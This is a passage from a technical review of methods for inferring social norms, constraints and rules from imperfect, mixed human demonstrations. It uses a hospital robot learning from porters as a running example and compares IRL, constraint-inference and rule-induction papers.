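The storks with higher temperatures tended to fly further ahead of the others. The researchers suggest that birds in front search for rising air while the birds behind follow their movements. If so, some of the behavior that the model treats as inconsistent serves a purpose that the model has no feature for, just as the hospital's robot had no feature for patients.

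### How much behaviour it takes to sort people

The results so far assume unlimited data. With a limited number of recordings, the learner also has to sort them correctly. Kausik, Tan and Tewari gave one of the first guarantees for this in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (2022). A Markov chain is a process in which the current situation determines the probabilities of the next one. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions that influence those probabilities.

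Their method estimates, for each trajectory, how often each situation leads to every other. Estimates from one short trajectory are noisy, so the method uses all the trajectories together to find the few directions in which the types differ, and ignores variation in other directions. It then measures the distance between each pair of trajectories and groups those that are close. EM can refine the groups afterwards.

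With J types and |S| situations, the method sorts every trajectory correctly, with high probability, from about J²|S| trajectories of length J^1.5 times the mixing time. These figures omit logarithmic factors and constants that depend on how different the types are. The mixing time is roughly how long it takes for someone's starting point to stop affecting where they are likely to be. The method would need more trajectories for a larger hospital, but longer ones only if porters took longer to get around it. In a simulated grid with two types, the method sorted 96.6% of trajectories correctly on average, compared with 73.2% for EM from random starting points.

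For MDPs, the guarantee requires the same action to have different consequences for different types. Ruth and Omar walk the same corridors, so an action has the same consequences for both, and the guarantee doesn't apply if they differ only in their choices. The hospital could instead use the Markov chain version, which records only the sequence of situations, not the actions. If the situations include whether the porter is being quiet or waiting for a patient, Ruth's and Omar's habits lead to different sequences.

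Either way, both types must often be in a situation where they differ, so rare encounters with patients would again be a problem.

### From types to norms

Even perfect sorting would give the hospital only a reward function for each adherence profile, of which K norms allow up to 2^K. To see when the learner can get from profiles to norms, let Nᵢ be the reward that norm i adds for someone who follows it, and let aᵢⱼ be 1 if type j follows the norm and 0 if not. The reward of type j is then

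Rⱼ = R₀ + a₁ⱼN₁ + a₂ⱼN₂ + … + a_KⱼN_K

where R₀ covers whatever everyone cares about, such as delivering the tray and saving effort. At best, the recordings determine each Rⱼ. Two limits can be derived from this equation.

If nobody follows norm i, every aᵢⱼ is 0 and Nᵢ disappears from the equation. The norm's value then has no effect on the recordings, so the learner can't infer it from them.

If the same types follow norms 1 and 2, the equation contains only their sum, N₁ + N₂. For example, both quiet and patients' right of way may be reasons to slow down at a ward door. Porters who follow both norms show how much slowing down is worth to them in total, but not how much each norm contributes. The learner can separate the contributions only if someone follows one norm without the other. When each norm affects a different decision, as in the four-number hospital, the learner can estimate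 a value for each decision even if everyone follows both norms. But it can't tell whether the two values come from two norms or from one norm with two parts.

Meeting both conditions isn't always enough. For example, a ward might have three porters and three norms: keeping quiet, giving way and leaving the left side of the corridor free. Each porter follows two of them.

| | Quiet | Giving way | Left side free |
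|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Chloe | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Every norm has followers, and for any two norms, some demonstrator follows one without the other. If the learner knows the profiles and R₀, it can recover each norm even though nobody follows one alone. Adding Ana's and Ben's rewards counts the norm of quiet twice and each of the other norms once. Subtracting Chloe's reward removes the other norms, and half of what remains is the norm of quiet.

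If the learner doesn't know the profiles, it could instead conclude that there are three larger norms, each followed by one porter, such as "keep quiet and give way" for Ana. This explains the trips equally well. But if the robot then adds up the three larger norms, it will count each real norm twice and value it at 8. A fourth porter who only kept quiet would be evidence for the smaller norms, because the learner would otherwise need a fourth norm to explain that porter.

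With only Ana and Ben, the learner couldn't recover the three norms from the reward functions alone, even if it knew the profiles. Adding any amount to the norm of quiet, which they share, and subtracting the same amount from each of the other two would leave both reward functions unchanged. In general, the learner needs at least as many different profiles as norms, unless it already knows which features belong to which norm.

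Latent-feature models are built for this structure. They give each demonstrator a list of yes-or-no entries, here one for each norm, rather than a single type. A standard prior, the Indian buffet process, leaves the number of entries open, much as the Chinese restaurant process leaves open the number of types.

Such a model can have far fewer parameters than a mixture. With five norms that each have their own decision, a mixture with all 32 profiles has 160 values and 31 independent mixing proportions. A latent-feature model needs only five values and the five probabilities that a porter follows each norm. It can also represent the profile the hospital wants for the robot, with "yes" for every norm, even if no porter has that profile. But this version assumes that everyone who follows a norm values it equally and that people who follow one norm are no more or less likely to follow another.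 Both limits above also apply.

### Declaring how much each demonstrator may lose

The methods so far rely on a model of how people choose. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace that model with a limit on how far each person may fall short. For each demonstrator k, the user specifies εₖ, the most that the demonstrator's behaviour could lose compared with the best possible behaviour under the true reward. The learner keeps the set of reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. The researchers call this the feasible reward set. The limits are linear constraints, so standard optimization software can search the set.

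In the hospital example, a pair of numbers such as (3, 3) gives the net values of keeping quiet and giving way. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that Ruth always keeps quiet and never gives way, and that Omar does the opposite.

| Net values | Ruth's loss | Omar's loss | Feasible if the limit is 0 | Feasible if the limit is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | No | Yes |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 3 | No | Yes |
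| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| (−3, −3) | 3 | 3 | No | Yes |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | No | No |

A limit of 0 treats both porters as optimal. Ruth's trips then imply that giving way isn't worth the effort, and Omar's imply that keeping quiet isn't. The only pair compatible with both is (0, 0), which makes following either norm no better or worse than breaking it. A limit of 3 keeps the true values of (3, 3), but it also keeps (0, 0) and even (−3, −3), under which both norms do harm. The learner therefore can't tell from the limits which of the remaining rewards is true.

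To choose among the feasible rewards, Kim and colleagues add a baseline, a way of behaving that the user knows or assumes to be much worse than the demonstrations. The learner picks the reward that puts the average demonstrator furthest above the baseline. If the baseline is a porter who ignores both norms, the learner picks exactly (3, 3).

This also works with more norms, where pooling fails. With K norms and K porters who each always follow a different one, the true loss per porter is 3(K − 1), and declaring that as the limit recovers a net value of 3 for every norm. With any other limit ε, each norm gets a net value of ε/(K − 1), so three norms and a limit of 3 give 1.5 each. As long as the limit is above zero, the robot will follow every norm when complying has its usual cost.

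But the size of the learned values comes entirely from the declared limit, and their sign comes from the baseline. If the user had chosen a baseline that keeps both norms, the learned values would be (−3, −3). The rule also doesn't distinguish norms from habits. If Omar always whistled as well as giving way, and Ruth never did, any division of the 3 between giving way and whistling would score equally well. The hospital therefore needs to know roughly how much each porter's omissions matter, which is much of what it wanted to learn. The researchers suggest treating unknown limits as settings to tune, starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking the results on separate data.

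They also suggest penalizing actions that no demonstrator took. This rules out some uninformative rewards, such as one that values everything equally. It would be risky here, because if none of the recorded porters followed a norm, it would penalize following that norm.

### What the feasible set guarantees

The theorems of Kim and colleagues assume that the declared limits are high enough to keep the true reward in the feasible set. Each new demonstrator can then only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. It shrinks exactly when some reward still in it would give the new demonstrator a loss above their declared limit. One way to ensure this is to add someone with a low limit who spends enough time in situations, or on actions, that the earlier demonstrations didn't cover. In the hospital, adding a porter with a limit of 0 who always keeps both norms would remove every reward that makes either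 norm harmful, but not (0, 0).

The researchers measure the remaining ambiguity by how much the truly optimal behaviour could lose under the worst reward in the set. One theorem shows that this loss is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal behaviour and has a low average limit. The theorem is little help with Ruth and Omar, because each of them breaks one norm on every trip.

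Another theorem applies even when no demonstrator is nearly optimal. It requires that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's behaviour rules it out. Under one of the correct rewards, that person must already lose almost as much as their limit allows, and changing from that reward to the wrong one must increase optimal behaviour's advantage over theirs. Their loss under the wrong reward then exceeds the limit. A finite number of suitable demonstrators can be enough.

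Ruth and Omar don't meet this condition. Their limits rule out rewards that make an omitted norm too valuable, such as (5, 5), but not (−3, −3), under which a porter who kept both norms would lose 6. Adding more porters who each break some norm wouldn't help, because changing to a reward under which every norm does harm always favours the people who comply less.

The researchers also compare the method with maximum entropy IRL and with methods that learn from rankings of demonstrations. For each, they construct data on which the other method makes a large error but the feasible set contains only correct or nearly correct rewards. In the maximum entropy case, one good demonstrator almost always picks the better of two options, and many bad ones always pick the other. Maximum entropy IRL favors the option that the majority picks. The bad demonstrators don't affect the feasible set because their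 declared limits are too loose to rule anything out. In the ranking case, two mediocre demonstrations and one perfect one each rank above a bad one. The ranking method assigns all the reward to the option chosen most often in the mediocre demonstrations, but the feasible-set method can use the perfect demonstrator's limit of 0.

These examples show that the other methods can fail badly, not that they usually do. The examples also depend on the user knowing who the good demonstrator is. Nobody in the hospital is clearly the good demonstrator, because Ruth and Omar fall equally short.

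### Portals and arithmetic tools

The experiments come closer to the hospital's problem. In the first, simulated travellers crossed a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that could carry them elsewhere. In one version, each traveller knew how to use only one portal and otherwise took the best route on foot. All the declared limits were 0.1. Kim and colleagues measured how much the truly optimal behaviour would lose under the learned reward, and averaged the result over 20 random maps.

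| Method | One traveller | Twenty travellers |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible set with a baseline | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Most travellers walked past any given portal, so maximum entropy IRL learned little from the one who used it. The feasible-set method improved greatly as the travellers together covered more portals. In another version, each new traveller knew all the portals the previous one knew and one more, so the twentieth behaved optimally. The loss fell from 0.428 to 0.002 with the feasible-set method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy IRL. The researchers left the ranking method out of the experiment, saying it did worse than both and needs a strict ordering of the demonstrators.

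The travellers differed in knowledge but all wanted to reach the same corner, so they are more like a porter who doesn't know about a norm than one who rejects it. The figures also describe the reward the method picked with its baseline rule, so they don't show that the demonstrations had ruled out all the bad rewards.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of the five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool. The researchers tested whether the trained model gave the correct solution a higher score than one with a single wrong tool.

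With the feasible-set method, the model preferred the correct solution 63.7% of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75.2% after learning from all five. The average across the different numbers of demonstrators was 70.2%. With maximum entropy IRL, the average was 32.3%, worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to maximum entropy IRL fitting the combined data of demonstrators who were all far from optimal. The experiment measured only these comparisons, and the researchers didn't train a model to solve the problems using the learned scores.

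The demonstrators also marked their omissions, writing "unknown" wherever a step needed a tool they didn't know. The baseline solution had "unknown" at every step, so the feasible-set method was set up to prefer the demonstrations to solutions made up entirely of omissions. Ruth's recordings have no such marker on the trips where she fails to give way.

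## What changes when the norms are prohibitions?

So far, every norm has had a weight that the learner trades off against effort. Some norms don't allow trade-offs. For example, the hospital wants porters to stay out of a day room between the kitchen and the ward at night, however much time the shortcut would save, because patients who can't sleep may sit there. Such a norm is a constraint, which removes options instead of making them less attractive.

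### Inferring a prohibition from a detour

People who obey a prohibition often do nothing that a camera could show, but sometimes they give something up. If the shortest route crosses the day room and porters walk round it, something is probably keeping them out. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a method. The learner already knows the reward, such as reaching the ward in as few steps as possible, and looks for the prohibitions that make the recorded trips most likely. The model is the maximum entropy formula with one change:

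P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if trip τ obeys the constraints C, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) now sums over only the trips that obey C. Removing attractive trips lowers Z(C), which makes every remaining trip more likely. The best constraint therefore removes the largest share of the trips the learner predicted without removing any recorded trips.

Suppose this part of the hospital has nine squares.

| North-west corner | North corridor | North-east corner |
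|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Day room | Ward |
| South-west corner | South corridor | South-east corner |

A porter walks from the kitchen to the ward, moving up, down, left or right and never entering a square twice. Each step carries a penalty of 1. With no prohibitions, the learner predicts that 54% of trips go straight across and 85% pass through the day room. It predicts that only 7% take the north corridor without entering the day room, but all ten recorded trips do this. The learner adds prohibitions greedily, one at a time.

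| Round | New prohibition | Share of expected trips removed | Probability of each recorded trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 7% |
| 1 | Day room | 85% | 50% |
| 2 | South corridor | 50% | 100% |

Only the first prohibition is real. The learner inferred the second because the porters never went south. If they had taken the south corridor on even one recorded trip, the learner would have stopped after the first round.

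If the constraint could be any size, forbidding everything that nobody did would always fit best. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding small prohibitions one at a time, stopping when the next one would not improve the fit by more than a set threshold. They prove that this greedy method removes at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

Given 100 demonstrations in a simulated nine-by-nine grid, the method found a forbidden type of terrain, a forbidden move and a forbidden square. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because travellers heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever do that anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a low threshold, it matched the recorded behaviour closely but inferred many prohibitions that didn't exist.

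The researchers also applied the method to recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They had first learned a reward from recordings of people crossing the empty space. The method detected the obstacle, along with three squares that were not part of it.

The learner needs to know the reward because demonstrators may take a detour out of preference rather than to obey a prohibition. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that it is difficult to say whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximizing a reward or doing both. If the porters prefer the north corridor because it is warmer, a learner that assumes they only want to minimize steps will wrongly infer that the south corridor is banned, however many trips it sees.

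### One trip through the day room

Under this model, a trip that breaks a constraint has zero probability. The probability of the whole set of recordings is the product of the individual trips' probabilities, so one such trip makes it zero. Scobee and Sastry state that the method can therefore learn a constraint only if no demonstration breaks it.

This makes partial demonstrations more damaging than they were with weights. Suppose Ruth never enters the day room, while Omar ignores the rule and crosses the room on 85% of his trips, the rate the step-counting reward predicts. The table compares a hard constraint with a penalty for entering the day room, fitted to the same pooled trips by maximum entropy IRL.

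| Who crosses the day room | Share of trips | Hard constraint learned? | Fitted penalty | Robot that maximizes the penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | Yes | No upper limit | Goes round |
| Someone, on one trip in 100 | 1% | No | 6.4 | Goes round |
| One porter in two | 43% | No | 2.1 | Goes round, narrowly |
| Two porters in three | 57% | No | 1.5 | Crosses |

Going round the forbidden area takes two extra steps, so the robot stays out as long as the penalty is above 2. Pooling the demonstrations shrinks the penalty gradually, as it shrank the value of quiet, but a single violation removes a hard constraint entirely. Pooled data therefore support only the prohibitions that every porter followed on every trip. If each porter follows a different prohibition and breaks all the others at least once, pooling data from even two porters leaves no prohibitions.

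Careful porters can cause the same loss. If they slip on 1% of trips, the chance of at least one slip in 100 trips is 63%.

### Prohibitions that tolerate violations

A soft constraint allows some violations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) assigns each trip a cost and requires that the average cost not exceed a threshold. If the threshold equals the lowest cost any trip can have, usually zero, every trip has to comply and the constraint is hard. With a higher threshold, some trips can exceed it as long as others keep the average down.

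Gaurav and colleagues developed a way to learn soft constraints. In their example, a soft limit of three units of energy applies to the average use across trips instead of to each trip. The learner first finds the behaviour that earns the most reward under the current constraint. It then raises the cost that the constraint assigns to that behaviour, while keeping the expert's average cost within the threshold. It repeats these steps until its behaviour resembles the expert's.

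In four simulated environments, the mean squared error of the learned constraint was 0.02–0.08, compared with 0.11–0.27 for an earlier method that learned hard constraints with a neural network. The demonstrations came from one kind of expert, and the researchers left mixed groups to future work.

An average limit describes Ruth and Omar poorly, though it is reasonable for a porter who occasionally has to cross the day room in an emergency. Their pooled trips fit a limit of 43% crossings. Because crossing saves time, a robot that maximized reward under this limit would cross, and so disturb the patients, on 43% of its trips, although Ruth never does and the hospital wants nobody to.

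*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each violation a penalty, estimated as the difference between the known reward and the reward that best explains the demonstrations. When the true prohibitions were hard, this method reproduced the demonstrated behaviour about as well as Scobee and Sastry's. A learner that had already estimated the penalties for particular colours and moves on one grid also learned faster and did better on a grid with a new layout than one that started afresh. But the method uses the same calculation as the penalty column above, so it has the same weakness when the demonstrators differ.

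### Different errands, one shared prohibition

Invented prohibitions arise when the recordings cover too little of the building. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use demonstrators with different goals to fill the gaps. A kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up, so demonstrations of both tasks are evidence about the same constraint. Likewise, a porter fetching linen from the south side of the hospital would show that the south corridor is open.

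The learner knows the reward for each task and assumes that one constraint applies to all of them. It considers only constraints that every expert satisfies, then repeats two steps:

1. For each task, it finds behaviour that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
2. It changes the constraint to penalize what its own behaviour does across all tasks and the experts' behaviour does not.

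The main test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with ten tasks that combined different starting points and destinations. The robot could walk through the walls, but every step inside one counted as a violation. A learner with demonstrations of only one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then taking their average or maximum also failed. The maximum, for instance, keeps every nonexistent wall that any of the ten learners inferred. Fitting one constraint to all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze, and the learner matched the experts' reward and violations across all the tasks after a single round.

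Recovering a constraint exactly is much harder. Kim, Swamy and colleagues prove that it can be done with as many suitable experts as there are combinations of situation and action, if each expert could have earned more reward by breaking the constraint. Even the nine-square hospital could need up to 36 experts. They therefore offer a weaker guarantee. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed collection, the learner will on average be nearly as safe as the experts on new tasks from that collection. The number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

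The method can also learn to forbid more than the original prohibition does. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference finds the states from which the expert can no longer avoid failure, as well as those where failure has already happened. If a porter with a heavy trolley can't stop within two metres, the learner also forbids approaching the day room at speed. This extra margin depends on how quickly the porter can stop, so it would make a robot that stops faster needlessly cautious and might be too small for one that stops more slowly. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) nevertheless uses this approach to train safety filters for robots.

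Observing more errands doesn't help with Omar, because the method requires every expert to satisfy the constraint. A constraint that assigns a cost of 1 to entering the day room and 0 to everything else fails that requirement as soon as Omar goes in. The method is designed for people who obey the same rules while pursuing different goals, but partial demonstrators may obey different rules even if they all want the same thing.

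### Sorting people by what they avoid

*Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses demonstrators who follow different constraints. For example, trucks and cars on a motorway should keep different distances, but a dataset may not record which vehicle is which. The paper's method, MM-ICRL, sorts the demonstrations into types and learns a separate constraint for each.

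The learner sorts whole trajectories instead of single actions, because people who follow different rules still behave alike most of the time. Ruth and Omar leave the kitchen in the same way, and only the rest of the trip shows who is avoiding the day room. For each type, the learner estimates how often a trajectory of that type includes each combination of situation and action. It then assigns each demonstration to the type under which it is most likely. This step is supported by a known theorem that no two ways of behaving produce the same frequencies for every combination.

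The learner then estimates, for each type, the probability that each action is allowed. Next, it trains an imitator for each type, rewarding actions that resemble that type's most distinctive ones and not those of the other types. It repeats the whole process until the imitators reproduce the demonstrations.

On seven-by-seven grids with two or three types of traveller, methods that did not sort by type recovered only one type's prohibitions. The researchers then simulated four robots, each in two versions that had to keep out of opposite areas. The table gives the share of runs in which the imitator of each version broke that version's prohibition.

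| Robot | No sorting | Sorting by single actions | Sorting by whole trajectories (MM-ICRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% and 50% | 25% and 93% | 0% and 0% |
| Ant | 0% and 67% | 34% and 37% | 0% and 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% and 100% | 73% and 100% | 55% and 28% |
| Walker | 100% and 100% | 100% and 0% | 31% and 25% |

Sorting by whole trajectories clearly helped, but the swimmer and the walker still broke their prohibitions often, even though the demonstrations contained no violations. The method recovered when the researchers gave 20% of the demonstrations random labels in the first round of training. In a preliminary test with real motorway data, it separated two groups of cars, those that kept at least 20 metres apart and those that kept at least 40. The imitators of the second group mostly kept the 40-metre distance.

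In the hospital, MM-ICRL could preserve the prohibition that pooling loses by inferring a ban on the day room for Ruth's type but not for Omar's. The method treats both results as correct, which makes sense for trucks and cars but doesn't determine which rules a new robot should follow.

Sorting also leaves fewer recordings per type, so each type has more places where nobody happened to go. Suppose two types of porter both avoid the day room but differ on some other norm, and each trip is equally likely to use the north or south corridor. Eight pooled trips have only a 0.8% chance of all using the same corridor. If the learner sorts them into two groups of four, there is a 23% chance that at least one group never uses one of the corridors. A robot that obeyed every prohibition inferred for any type would obey false ones based on these unused corridors, along with the real norms.

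### Separate preferences, shared prohibitions

Shah and colleagues' method, MOCI, separates people's preferences from prohibitions that apply to everyone. Each hidden type of demonstrator has its own reward weights, but all types share one set of constraints, C. Unlike the methods above, MOCI doesn't require the reward to be given in advance. It estimates the types and their weights by expectation-maximization, then adds constraints greedily, at each step choosing the square whose removal most increases the likelihood of all the demonstrations together.

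In the grid test described earlier, MOCI received 20 unlabelled trajectories, ten from experts who preferred grass and ten from experts who preferred rocks. It recovered both preferences and the ban on water, but it also wrongly inferred bans on squares that neither group had visited.

The researchers compared MOCI with two methods from 2021 that assume a single kind of expert. On a five-by-five grid, MOCI's mean squared error in the constraints was 0.027, versus 0.25 for a successor to Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for a neural-network method.

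A further test by Shah and colleagues suggests that this improvement does not come from separating the types. They ran MOCI with one type and with two on each of 50 random sets of mixed demonstrations.

| | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the constraints | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| Share of true prohibitions found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Share of inferred prohibitions that were true | 85.7% | 86.9% |

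Sorting the travellers into two types explained the trajectories slightly better, but the differences in the constraints were much smaller than the variation between runs. All the travellers avoided the water whatever their preferences, so sorting them added little. Most of the improvement over the earlier methods must come from something else, perhaps from learning the reward rather than assuming it.

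MOCI's list of candidate constraints contains only squares that no expert visited. The likelihood of a trajectory is the sum of the contributions of all the types, and every contribution is zero if the trajectory breaks a constraint in C. If one expert enters a square even once, forbidding that square would reduce the likelihood of that trajectory, and therefore of the whole dataset, to zero, even if every other trajectory avoids the square.

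Shah and colleagues motivate the method with drivers who differ in style but share speed limits and lane boundaries. With real traffic data, one speeding driver would remove the speed limit from the list. They acknowledge that MOCI can't represent a speed limit that people occasionally break.

In the hospital, Omar's first trip through the day room would have the same effect. The learner would still have to account for Ruth's detours, and if it has a feature for the day room, it could give that feature a negative weight for her type. It would then misread her obedience to a rule as a personal dislike, like the dislike of rocks that MOCI correctly inferred for grass-lovers.

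### Losing a norm or inventing one

A learner that treats a place as prohibited if no one in the recordings enters it can miss a prohibition that some people break, or invent one where nobody happened to go. Collecting more recordings makes the second error less likely but the first more likely. Suppose one porter in ten ever enters a particular square. The chance that the recordings show nobody in it is 59% with 5 porters and 12% with 20. With more porters, the learner is therefore more likely to miss a real prohibition if the square is the day room, but less likely to invent one if it is a corridor that few porters need.

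The learner can distinguish the two cases by comparing how often people went somewhere with how often the reward predicts they would. The reward predicts that 85% of trips will cross the day room, so if only 10% do, the fitted penalty is 4.0. If the reward predicts that 10% of trips will use a corridor and 10% do, the penalty is zero. A hard constraint can't represent this difference, because it treats one violation the same as a thousand. A penalty can, although pooling dilutes it when many people ignore the rule.

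The learner can't infer a prohibition from the comparison if the prohibition doesn't affect anyone's route. Glazier and colleagues left missed prohibitions out of their evaluation for this reason, since a forbidden square may not be near any reasonable path. A missed prohibition matters later if the robot gets a new destination and the forbidden square is on the way.

An invented prohibition can also persist after the robot starts work, because a robot that avoids the south corridor never produces a trip showing that the corridor is open. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a learner that chooses new starting points and destinations to get demonstrations where it is uncertain about a constraint. In the hospital, it could ask a porter to deliver something to a room off the south corridor. But a new errand can't help the learner recover a hard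 constraint that Omar has already broken, because the model must still assign his earlier trip through the day room a probability above zero, even if he walks round the room this time.

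## Can norms be learned as explicit rules?

The constraint learners above mostly learn which squares on a map are forbidden, which is little help in another building. A rule such as "if you are in a ward at night, keep quiet" applies to any ward. It has a condition and a requirement and is either in force or not, whereas a reward weight only sets how much quiet matters relative to everything else. A nurse can also read and correct a rule, which is hard to do with a weight of 1.45.

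A rule can also be in force even though people often break it. A learner can therefore estimate separately whether the rule exists and how often people follow it, while a single reward weight mixes the two.

### Norms in temporal logic

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) describe a robot that should care for a patient if and only if the patient's last signal was consent. The patient signals only occasionally, so the robot has to remember the last signal. They write this norm in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "at the next step" and "until" to ordinary logic. In plain English, the norm is that whenever the patient consents, the robot must give care until the patient withdraws consent, and must then give no care until the patient consents again.

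To infer such norms from behaviour, the learner needs a measure of how badly someone breaks them. Kasenberg and Scheutz had introduced one a year earlier, called violation cost. It is the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete from a recording for the rest to satisfy the norm, with later steps counting for less. The learner searches for short formulas that the demonstrators break much less than someone acting at random would. This comparison filters out formulas that anyone would satisfy without trying.

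Kasenberg and colleagues tested an early form of IRL on the consent problem. In each of 500 trials, it chose the wrong action on 30–70% of steps. Its reward could depend only on the current situation, which didn't include the patient's last signal. Including the signal would fix this, but they reply that a designer who knew which past events to record would practically know the norm already. That is a good reply for a robot that must learn norms its designers didn't foresee, though the designers of a hospital robot would surely think of consent.

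The comparison was also one-sided. Kasenberg and colleagues expected norm inference to take a long time to find the consent rule, because the formula is complex, and they reported no run in which it found the rule. In a second test, the demonstrators pursued random rewards on a grid of 16 squares and followed no norms. A learner that inferred norms from their behaviour often earned nearly as much reward as they did. The method can therefore describe many kinds of behaviour, but it will also find "norms" where there are only preferences.

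A learner can still miss norms written as explicit rules when each demonstrator follows only some of them. A porter acting at random breaks a yes-or-no norm half the time. With two norms in the hospital, porters break each one on 39% of the pooled trips, so the learner can still detect both. With three, they break each one on 50.3% of the trips, and the learner has no reason to infer any of them.

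Norms can also conflict. If the robot stops suddenly to give way to a patient outside a ward, its tray may rattle and break the norm of quiet. In *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, Kasenberg (2018) gives each norm a weight, and the robot minimizes the weighted sum of its violations. If quiet has a weight of 2 and giving way a weight of 3, two steps of rattling add 4 to the sum and blocking the patient for one step adds 3, so the robot doesn't stop. A companion method estimates the weights by looking for those whose best policy comes closest to what the demonstrators did.

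These weights matter only when norms conflict. Otherwise the robot follows every norm with a weight above zero, so it needn't drop a norm just because pooling has made its weight small. But the companion method has to start from a list of norms, and the weights it learns still depend on whose trips the hospital recorded.

### Rules that one lapse removes

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little report that these logical methods were feasible only in small domains. They propose a much simpler learner, which treats the first action it observes in a situation as obligatory. If it later observes a different action there, it treats both as permitted. It treats any action it hasn't observed as forbidden.

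Scheutz and Little tested their algorithm in a simulated supermarket. After 1,000 recorded trips to fetch a basket, it had learned an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 squares an agent might need to cross. Many of these "obligations" are probably just good routes, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. Still, an agent restricted to these actions could fetch the basket almost every time from the start of training, while an unrestricted one needed about 1,500 practice rounds. A second algorithm compared two full shopping trips at the places they had in common and inferred more recognizable norms, such as getting a basket and paying before leaving.

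The method assumes that all the demonstrators follow the same norms. When Ruth keeps quiet at a ward door and Omar doesn't, it treats both quiet and noise as permitted. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, start instead with every possible obligation and drop any that a recorded run violates. One lapse by Omar would permanently remove the obligation, just as it removed a hard constraint on the day room. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore describe an extension that can handle violations.

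### Weighing many rules at once

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) instead let the probability of each rule rise and fall. Their learner watches other agents in a game and assumes that they share one set of rules while pursuing their own interests. The 68 candidate rules are either prohibitions, such as one against stepping onto a square that holds apples on someone else's land, or obligations with a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For instance, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

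The learner initially gives each rule a 5% chance of being in force, independently of the others. After seeing someone take action a in situation s, it updates the probability of rule v by Bayes' rule:

new P(v) ∝ P(a | s, v) × old P(v)

To calculate P(a | s, v), the learner plans as if it were the other agent, knew the rule and wanted to comply. It assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational, so violations are less likely when the rule is in force but never impossible. Breaking a prohibition subtracts 1 from the reward. If two actions are otherwise equally good, someone who knows the prohibition breaks it 27% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who doesn't know it. Sixteen compliant choices would raise the rule's probability from 5% to just over 95%, and each violation would offset between one and two compliant choices.

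The 68 rules can form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets, which is too many to consider, so the learner updates each rule as if it were the only one.

In the main experiment, the learner spent 300 steps watching three experienced agents, a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian", who all knew the same five rules. Some duties applied to only one role. The farmer, for example, had to pay the cleaner in apples. Agents in different roles looked different, and the candidate obligations named the roles, so a farmer's ignoring a dirty river was not evidence against the cleaner's duty. The learner adopted every rule whose probability reached 95%.

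In the table, recall is the share of the five real rules that the learner adopted, and precision is the share of its adopted rules that were real. The figures are averages over repeated runs.

| Steps watched | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

After 300 steps, the learner had typically found about four of the five rules in force, along with roughly nine that were not. When only one rule was in force, final precision was just 6%. Still, Oldenburg and Tan contrast those 300 steps with the millions that learners need when they adapt by trial and error.

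They give two reasons for the surplus rules. First, the learner can mistake a situation that never arose for a forbidden one. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so nobody was seen walking about when it was more than 55% polluted, and the learner inferred that walking was forbidden then. Second, some rules overlap. A duty to clean the river when pollution is above 30% implies a duty to clean it above 40%, but a learner that updates each rule separately can't detect that the second is redundant. Redundant rules lower the precision without necessarily changing what the robot does, as the false ban on walking would, so the precision figures probably make the problem look worse than it is.

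The learner also missed a real rule. After 300 steps, it gave the farmer's duty to pay an average probability of only 40%. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, and the learner counted these failures as evidence against the duty. It would make the same mistake with a porter who wants to give way but can't while carrying a full tray.

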